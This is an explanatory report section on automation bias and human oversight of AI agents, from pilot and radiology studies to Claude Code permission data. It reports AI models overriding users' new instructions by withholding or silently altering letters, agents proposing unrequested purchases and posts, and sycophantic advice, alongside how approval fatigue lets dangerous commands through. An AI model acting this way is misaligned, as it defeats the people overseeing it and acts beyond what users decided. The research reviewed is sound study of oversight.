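### What training and experience did not fix

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found automation bias in experts, beginners and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. They treated the two as overlapping problems of attention. This fits the results of the three-job experiment and the behavior of the Berlin students, who followed the aid despite a clear warning.

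Experiencing a failure may influence people more than a warning does. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same life-support task in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in practice were less likely to check it properly. In the second of the 2012 experiments, a failure also changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did. But a good assistant rarely fails, so its users get little of this experience.

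Letting the machine do less might also reduce the risk. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 for exactly opposite to +1 for identical. When the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it (an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to take over, they tended to perform worse if it had been doing more (−0.34 across nine experiments).

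The penalty looked largest when the machine went beyond analysing information and selected an action. Among experiments that crossed this line, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Ruth's assistant is well past it, since it selects whom she should contact and what she should offer. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by the meta-analysts' own group and one of them the Berlin study, which is too little evidence to base a design rule on.

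A breakdown, like the Monday when the assistant is offline and Ruth has to write her own list, is also a different problem from a bad proposal. On bad proposals, the evidence about how much the machine should do is mixed. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, tested pilots whose aircraft was icing up. The pilots performed worse with wrong information than with no aid, and worse still when the aid also recommended what to do. In Berlin, by contrast, the aid that only named the cause misled six of 14 students, the one that also recommended repairs misled seven, and the one that could carry them out misled five. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference, but these results don't suggest that leaving more of the work to the person protects against a wrong diagnosis.

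Researchers also dispute whether these findings carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied nuclear control rooms, doubt that experiments on simpler systems can predict performance in complex ones, which they think differ in kind. They think researchers should observe the complex work first and draw their principles from it. They reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that the pattern from the meta-analysis did not appear in such settings.

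Their objection is strongest against the averages and weaker against the findings on Layton's flight planners and Olson and Sarter's 757 crews, who were professionals doing a version of their own job. Still, a three-hour session with unfamiliar software is very different from Ruth's eleventh Monday with an assistant that has information about her clients.

### Doctors and AI advice

A later study tested medical experts using current tools and cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten images were for practice, and the researchers had made the suggested grade wrong for 12 of the other 40.

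| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This confirms that experts are vulnerable, but it also qualifies the older conclusion. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to answer correctly, though their accuracy still fell by nearly half.

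The figures probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. A 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital would accept from a tool, and no patient depended on these readings. But so many wrong suggestions should also have given the radiologists good reason to be suspicious.

A smaller effect appeared when experts formed a view before they saw the AI's. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases its advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the tasks and scoring differed. Still, the smaller effect is consistent with Layton's first case, where pilots who had to work out a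 route themselves noticed more.

Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts when they were hurried, but hurried pathologists gave in to wrong advice no more often than unhurried ones. When the hurried pathologists did give in, however, they moved further towards the wrong advice.

More recently, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of chatbot advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half the doctors had access to sound advice throughout, while the others had access to advice with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Scores averaged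 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune, though it is more preparation than most professionals get before an assistant starts planning their week. The trial could not show whether the training helped at all, because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors.

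## Do people check what today's AI agents ask them to approve?

Most of the data on how people approve the work of current agents comes from programmers, who adopted them first. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for the work ahead.

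How often people approve or reject plans doesn't show how well they check them. People can check carefully and still approve nearly everything, or reject a lot without catching mistakes. The 39% may therefore be less encouraging than it sounds for Ruth, who approves a plan every Monday.

### The same approval rate from very different reviewers

Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate as high as 97% suggests that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate can't show it. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, d the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects (detection), and f the share of good proposals that the reviewer also rejects (false rejection). The approval rate is then

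A = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The table gives three imaginary reviewers who all approve about 97% of what they see.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals (p) | Detection (d) | False rejection (f) | Approval rate (A) | Bad proposals approved, per 10,000 seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| Poor | 0.1% | 13.6% | 3% | 97% | about 9 |
| Doesn't read, rejects at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 291 |

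The perfect reviewer rejects 300 of 10,000 proposals, all of them bad. The poor reviewer also rejects about 300, but only one or two of those are bad. The third reviewer's decisions are no better than chance. A record of clicks shows only the approval rate, so it can't be used to tell these reviewers apart.

An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, so rejections have fallen from 7% to 3%. This could be because users have stopped reading the requests, because Claude now proposes fewer commands that anyone should reject, or because the product's many newer users are less particular about what they approve.

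### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

In a seeded error test, researchers place a known flaw among ordinary proposals to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with Claude Code, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

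Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way, too small to explain the low rate. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, the fall in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. Late in a session, testers rejected only 5% of dangerous commands, while ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of all requests, most of which are probably harmless. The comparison is loose because these are different people, but it suggests that by then testers were rejecting commands almost at random.

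The 13.6% may not hold for people at work, because the testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. They might have been more careful with their own projects. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result would be the same whether every tester read about one request in seven or one tester in seven read every request and the others read none. The remedies would differ, because in the second case an employer could look for the careful people and have them do the reviewing.

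The 17% and 5% figures also come from different testers and don't show how the same people change as they tire. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner, so unless the researchers randomized when the command appeared, some of the decline could be due to which testers got that far. Anthropic doesn't report how often these testers rejected harmless commands.

Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure for people, because it published the study to justify making an automated check the default in place of human approval. It reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the company had earlier written that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The 13.6% is best read as an estimate of what people do when they are busy with something else, which is consistent with the flight-simulator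 experiments of the 1990s.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to induce it deliberately. An attacker who could choose the timing would wait until the user had already handled many requests.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval becomes a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. If a person approves every action but stops only one bad action in twenty, the system is officially at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale but in practice close to level 7, where the computer acts and then reports.

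### When people did notice

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, but the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. That makes these seven AI-initiated in a way that most of a coding agent's commands are not.

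Participants who had to approve each action separately stopped 59.6% of the seven actions and took about eight seconds per decision. They also chose sensibly among them. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it post about the trip.

Checking was easier here than in the Claude Code test. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so a participant who looked was quite likely to find something, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. The study took about eleven minutes, too short for much fatigue, and the software described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. But an unrequested lounge pass isn't necessarily a mistake, because some travellers would be glad of one, so the 59.6% reflects participants' preferences as well as their vigilance.

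Another 35 participants first set their own rule, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them, so overall they stopped only about 40% of unrequested actions.

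It isn't clear why these participants were more lenient. Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended, and those who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see the requests it covered, which left the more permissive people to answer. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the agent asked 31 of the 35 about a $12 travel insurance policy, and 61% of those 31 approved it, compared with 35% of the participants who had to approve every action separately. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already dealt with the matter. They reported as much control over the agent as the other participants did.

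### Users who no longer want to be asked

The 97% covers only the requests users still receive, and many have arranged to receive fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given standing permission for some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

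Many of these standing permissions are broader than they look. A user may allow Claude Code to run any program written in the Python programming language because running these programs is routine. But one can delete files or send data anywhere, so the permission allows almost everything. Matt Robb had the same problem when he let Muse answer Marketplace messages.

People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so the increase may not mean they had grown complacent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), and more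 experienced users did so in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Interviews with 17 experienced developers make this plausible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found that they also supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work together, watching it happen and reviewing the results, so a developer who approves every permission request without reading it may still read all the code before using it.

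However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. Users who have switched off permission requests can object only by interrupting, whereas before they could have rejected a request. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and these would need more intervention anyway. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with supervision. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

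According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. They may be right to do so. Nobody planted errors in those turns, so the interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how often users should have stepped in.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of software practitioners said that their attention to the agent was limited or had declined over time. Some interviewees in the same study skipped the agent's explanations of its reasoning, or gave up on them, because there was too much to read.

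Watching and stepping in would also suit Ruth less well than it suits a programmer, who can test what an agent has written and discard it if it fails. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions Anthropic sampled from customers who build on its models appeared to be irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is most of what Ruth's assistant does.

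### Editing a plan doesn't always improve it

Since Claude Code's users reject so many plans, it seems natural to have people focus on plans instead of single actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps. In the study, 248 people used an agent that first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose six tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan, so that three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were good.

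One group of participants could edit the plan before the agent started, a second could approve or correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the agent got the correct result in three of the tasks and on average.

| Task | Neither | Corrects actions | Edits the plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
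| Setting an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, often badly carried out) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. The instructions had taught participants to fix this by splitting the step. Even when they could edit the plan, the result was still wrong nearly nine times in ten.

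The agent's plan for the alarm was already correct, and people's edits lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. Editing lowered the average quality of all three good plans and of one flawed plan.

The plan for the trip was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who approved each action had a chance to notice this and did so more often, but more than three-quarters of their trips still came out wrong. Over the whole experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan had a wrong result. Similarly, Olson and Sarter's pilots could approve a sensible instruction without foreseeing how the automation would carry it out.

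People who could edit the plan were not reliably better at telling good plans from bad, either. The study by He and colleagues asked participants whether they expected each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The unedited currency plan never did, yet between 80% and 89% of those who couldn't change it trusted it. Participants who could edit the plan reported more mental effort and less confidence in it.

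Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But the plans were easy to believe because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than current ones, and the participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about today's agents. Editing may even have become harder since then, because as plans improve, fewer need repair, and a person who edits by habit is more likely to make a good plan worse.

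In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites, using four ways of dividing the work between person and agent. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did occur. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise when their judgement was needed. With so few people spread over four strategies, the evidence is suggestive rather than firm, but it fits the trip to Japan, where a good plan gave no protection once the agent started choosing badly.

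Showing the agent's work more clearly may not be enough to close this gap. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but didn't make those answers meaningfully more accurate.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

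Claude Code's users reject plans thirteen times as often as single requests. Of the several possible explanations, Anthropic emphasises repetition. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day but far fewer plans, so a habit of approving plans has less chance to form. The fall in the share of dangerous commands the testers rejected, from 17% early in a session to 5% later, supports this. But fatigue within a session can't explain why they let through 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, although they may have brought the habit from their ordinary work.

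Plans are also easier to understand than commands, because a plan describes in ordinary words work that the user has just asked for, while a command is a line of code whose effects the user has to predict. The people in Yan's experiment, who read plain descriptions, stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did. But difficulty understanding commands can't be the main reason the testers failed, since they were professionals and the planted command was clearly dangerous.

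Another possible explanation is that plans deserve to be rejected more often than commands do. A piece of software can usually be written in several reasonable ways, and a user may prefer a different one from the agent's. Rejecting a plan can mean "yes, but use the old database". In the formula, p would then be much higher for plans than for commands, and the rejection rates could differ this much even if people gave both the same attention. The results from He and colleagues make this explanation more credible, because their participants often changed good plans and often trusted a bad one. A 39% rejection rate may mostly reflect people's preferences about how to do their own work.

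Timing probably matters too, because rejecting a plan loses little before work has started, while rejecting a command may stall a half-finished job. Once users have approved a plan, they may also feel that they have approved everything in it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If so, reviewing the plan partly replaces reviewing the commands, and the two rates aren't independent measures of how careful people are.

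None of these studies planted equally serious flaws in plans and in single actions and showed both to the same people, so nobody knows how much each explanation contributes. If plans get more scrutiny because they are rare and readable, Ruth's Monday plan should get some too, since it comes once a week in plain English. If users reject plans because they already have an idea of how they want the work done, she is less likely to reject hers, because she sees it before she has thought about the week, while a programmer usually sees a plan minutes after describing the task.

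She at least has her own goal to judge the plan by. Claude Code's users had also decided what software they wanted, and the participants in He and colleagues' and Yan's studies had a written task to compare with the agent's proposals. Even Yan's lounge pass was for a trip that was already part of the day. None of these people had to judge a proposal like the introductions to hospital groups, where the assistant also chooses the goal. Ruth might look harder at such a proposal because it is unexpected. But if the emails are polite and the names are right, she has no task description to help her notice that something is wrong.

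## What happens when an assistant handles a person's working relationships?

Most items in Ruth's plan go to people, who draw conclusions about her from what they receive, whereas the commands that programmers approve go to a computer. Suppose that Gareth, the purchasing manager of a large frozen-food client, is returning to work after heart surgery. The assistant finds the date in an old email, drafts a warm note and schedules it for nine o'clock on his first morning back. Ruth approves it along with everything else, and Gareth is touched because he thinks she remembered.

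The assistant, not Ruth, chose to write to Gareth, picked the morning and wrote the note. If the item had been an order for cardboard, it wouldn't matter who made those choices, because the cardboard would be just as useful. But Gareth values the note because he takes it as a sign that Ruth was thinking about him and wishes him well.

Whether and when a message arrives can matter as much as its wording. A quick reply suggests that somebody is there, which is why Matt Robb's buyer waited outside his building. The family firms that Ruth stopped calling in the autumn may conclude that she has lost interest in them, though she made no such decision.

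Assistants also handle incoming messages. *The strangeness of writing e-mails for AI agents instead of human colleagues*, by Rodriguez Louro, describes agents that sort an inbox, summarise it and draft the replies. Their summaries tend to include what the sender stated explicitly, such as a date or a task, and are more likely to omit a request that relies on shared history or a gentle hint. This is an informal observation, not a measurement, but it could affect Ruth. If a client who wants a visit writes only that it has been a while since the last one, a summary might list the email as needing no action.

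### Why it matters who wrote the message

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, treat a message as evidence about its sender's character. They ask people to rate, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate in this way (w) and how likely a cold person would be to do so (c). They then calculate

signal validity for warmth = w / (w + c)

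A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help to tell a warm sender from a cold one. Gareth might think a warm account manager is very likely to remember his first day back, and score that 9. He might think a cold one is unlikely to, and score that 2. The result is 9/11, or 0.82. If he then learns that everyone at Ruth's company has an assistant that drafts such notes, he might raise the cold manager's score to 7, which lowers the result to 9/16, or 0.56. The note is as kind as before, but he can learn very little about Ruth from it.

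To test whether people reason like this, Khadpe and colleagues asked 119 participants to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend, John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. ChatGPT had written both messages, but only some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped. Those who saw it took the apology as weaker evidence that John was warm and the blame as weaker evidence that he was cold. In a second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. People therefore seemed to discount the message rather than hold the use of AI against the sender.

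In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), however, many participants took heavy use of AI as a sign of laziness, and they became harsher as the disclosed share of AI writing rose. The review *Human 2.0?* concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the idea that the sender has outsourced a personal effort.

All these experiments concern who wrote the words, but Ruth's assistant also chose who received them. Gareth might mind that more. Many people send birthday cards with a verse someone else wrote, but they usually decide for themselves who gets one.

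### How colleagues judge messages written with AI

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about a congratulatory email written with a low, medium or high level of AI help (University of Florida, *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*). Each participant saw one email, presented as either their own or their supervisor's (Euronews, 2025).

When the supervisor had used little AI, 83% of participants considered the supervisor sincere and 95% found the email professional. When the supervisor had used a lot, only 40% to 52% considered the supervisor sincere, and 69% to 73% found the email professional. But people who believed the email was their own rated it about the same regardless of how much AI help they had supposedly used. Ruth is therefore a poor judge of how Gareth will react to her note, which may still feel like her own work.

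These figures describe readers who know what the AI did. According to USC Marshall, Cardon's business school, the researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited. Real emails have no such highlighting, and readers are bad at finding these passages without it. In a preregistered experiment with LinkedIn posts, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers could barely tell which posts AI had altered, and when in doubt they assumed a person had written them. The experiment found no clear difference in how trustworthy the two kinds of post seemed.

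In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text message for about seven minutes. They randomly gave some of them Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that the user can send with one tap. Participants couldn't see whether a message they received was a suggested one.

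People who suspected their partner of using more suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them, but their suspicions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Because Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned who had the suggestions, they could also estimate the effect of actually using them. Using more suggestions made people seem more cooperative and likeable to their partners, perhaps because the suggestions tended to be cheerful. In a second experiment, conversations became gloomier when the researchers supplied gloomy suggestions.

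The participants were strangers with no ongoing relationship, and a person picked each reply, so the result is weak evidence about a ten-year business relationship or an assistant that decides on its own to write. It does show that AI can make someone better liked as long as nobody suspects its use, and that suspicion can hurt people who didn't use it. Once Ruth's clients learn that her company uses assistants, they may discount the notes she writes herself.

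### When the alternative is no message at all

Most of these experiments compare a message that involves AI with one that doesn't, but busy people often wouldn't write at all without help. Nadeem Sarwar, a technology journalist, used to rarely reply to rejected story ideas, despite wanting to be courteous and stay in touch with the senders. In Digital Trends' *How I’m using Google’s Gemini AI app to make me more human*, Sarwar describes giving Google's Gemini the gist of a reply: the idea is good, the subject is outside Sarwar's field, and the sender should keep pitching. Gemini then writes the email in a few seconds.

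This is one enthusiastic user's account, but the benefit is plausible. Khadpe and colleagues' findings give it some support, since a kind message that readers discount may still be better than silence, though no experiment described here compared the two. Sarwar also decided whom to answer and what to tell them, and left only the wording to Gemini.

Ruth could gain in the same way. Her assistant helped her win back two lapsed customers, and it could send renewal reminders to the twenty-six clients missing from her list. Most of them would probably welcome an accurate reminder, whoever wrote it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research finding that people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. Cardon and Coman similarly suggest using AI for reminders and factual announcements,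 but as little as possible for praise, congratulations and personal feedback.

The assistant might also just tell Ruth that Gareth is back on Monday. Secretaries have long reminded their bosses of birthdays, and few people feel cheated by it, because the boss still has to want to call.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

A much larger body of evidence about people who let AI speak for them comes from their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic at the time. AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

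They wanted to know how often a conversation might disempower the user. They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or press them into ranking economic needs above nature. In a third case, which is very close to passive approval, the person sees the forest accurately and wants to protect it but, being short of time, lets the AI draft a public comment that doesn't express that.

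A transcript rarely shows what the user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compared this potential to that of seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The potential exists even if the doctor serves the patient well. They counted disempowerment as *actual* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

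| Kind | Potential | Actual | Conversations with signs of the actual kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude's answers could give the user false beliefs | The user adopts a false belief | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user makes judgements that conflict with their own values | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions or actions that involve values to Claude | The user acts against their own values | 0.018% |

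The figures in the last column are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message seldom returns to the same chat to report it.

Severe potential was also rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The subject made a big difference. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%.

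In conversations with potential for action distortion, Claude most often supplied a complete script. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by work and careers. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. The users asked what to reply, accepted the text with little or no change, and came back for the next one. Other users got scripts for job interviews or breaking up with a partner.

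Sharma and colleagues could see that users accepted these texts, but usually could not tell whether they sent them. In about 50 cases, users reported sending a partner, a relative or an ex a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had been rejected or blocked, or had made a family quarrel worse.

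Users nevertheless tended to like conversations with this potential. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were much lower than average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't found out the beliefs were false.

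People who rate chats aren't typical users, and some may have been grateful for a well-written message. High ratings also don't necessarily make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that selecting answers by its scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers.

The classification is only approximate. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". That is a lenient test, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those a person had rated "severe".

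For Ruth, a bigger limitation is that these were consumer chats, and the patterns were most common in personal ones. The users had also generally asked Claude what to say, whereas Ruth's assistant drafts messages without being asked. A chat user has to copy the text and send it, which gives them a chance to reconsider that Ruth doesn't get when she presses her large button. Office emails are usually less intimate, but an assistant may handle hundreds of them. We therefore can't apply the 8% or the 0.018% to her work, or even say whether they are too high or too low.

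The same method might also miss passive approval. The classifier looked for people who repeatedly asked what to do or told Claude that it knew best, and someone who silently approves a plan does neither. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowerment if it serves the person's own values, which leaves open whether the person still loses something.

### Advice that takes the user's side

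An assistant can also damage a relationship by agreeing with its user too readily. Suppose the bakery's buyer complains about a late delivery, and Ruth sends a sharp reply, then asks the assistant whether she was unfair. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such situations in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, where sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery.

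In one study, 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where other users had judged the writer to be at fault.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model that either supported or criticised them. Those with the supportive model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a conflict. Of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 50% contained an apology or admission of fault after flattering advice,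 compared with 75% after critical advice. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not protect them, although they trusted it less than advice they believed came from a person.

Flattery may not explain the whole difference. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that they instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which may have made some of its users more apologetic than they would have been without advice. The experiments had no neutral adviser for comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

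The evidence for dependence is weaker than the title suggests. After one conversation, people trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The second figure is only what people said they would do, and nobody followed up to see whether they formed a habit or made up with the other person. But these results fit the high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found.

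Cheng and colleagues also noticed that flattering answers mentioned the other person less often. In a chat, Ruth could ask how the buyer might see things. But an assistant that plans her week can take her side by leaving the apology out of Monday's plan, so she never gets to approve or reject it.

### When past conversations override a new decision

An assistant that flatters the user gives too much weight to what the user wants now. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, describes the opposite problem, in which an assistant overrides a new instruction without permission because of its picture of the user from earlier conversations. Those conversations are between the user and the assistant, though the resulting letters go to other people.

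Yang first tested six AI models. Each discussed the dismissal of a senior employee, Alex, with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back. The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it least often, in four of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied in all 130 runs, so the earlier conversation evidently made them less likely to comply.

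Changes that the executive hadn't requested are harder to notice than a refusal. They appeared in 71 of the 197 letters, and most softened the message without reversing it. The models went further in another scenario, where a founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided against it and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses announced the founder's decision. Another 45 withheld the email, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

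Yang ran an experiment with 360 American adults to see whether they would notice such a switch. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When the lead investor pulled out most of their own money, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant's replies were scripted, and the table shows three of the six versions.

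| What the assistant did | Sent a letter cancelling the investment | Sent a letter suspending it | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 53 of 60 | 0 | 7 |
| Objected openly, citing their earlier work together | 34 of 57 | 0 | 23 |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 7 of 60 | 45 | 8 |

Three-quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it. Afterwards, they rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed. Participants who asked for changes got a corrected letter if they objected to the suspension, but if they asked only for a different tone, they got a better-written letter that still contained the suspension. Ruth similarly corrects the wording of her drafts but not the choice of clients.

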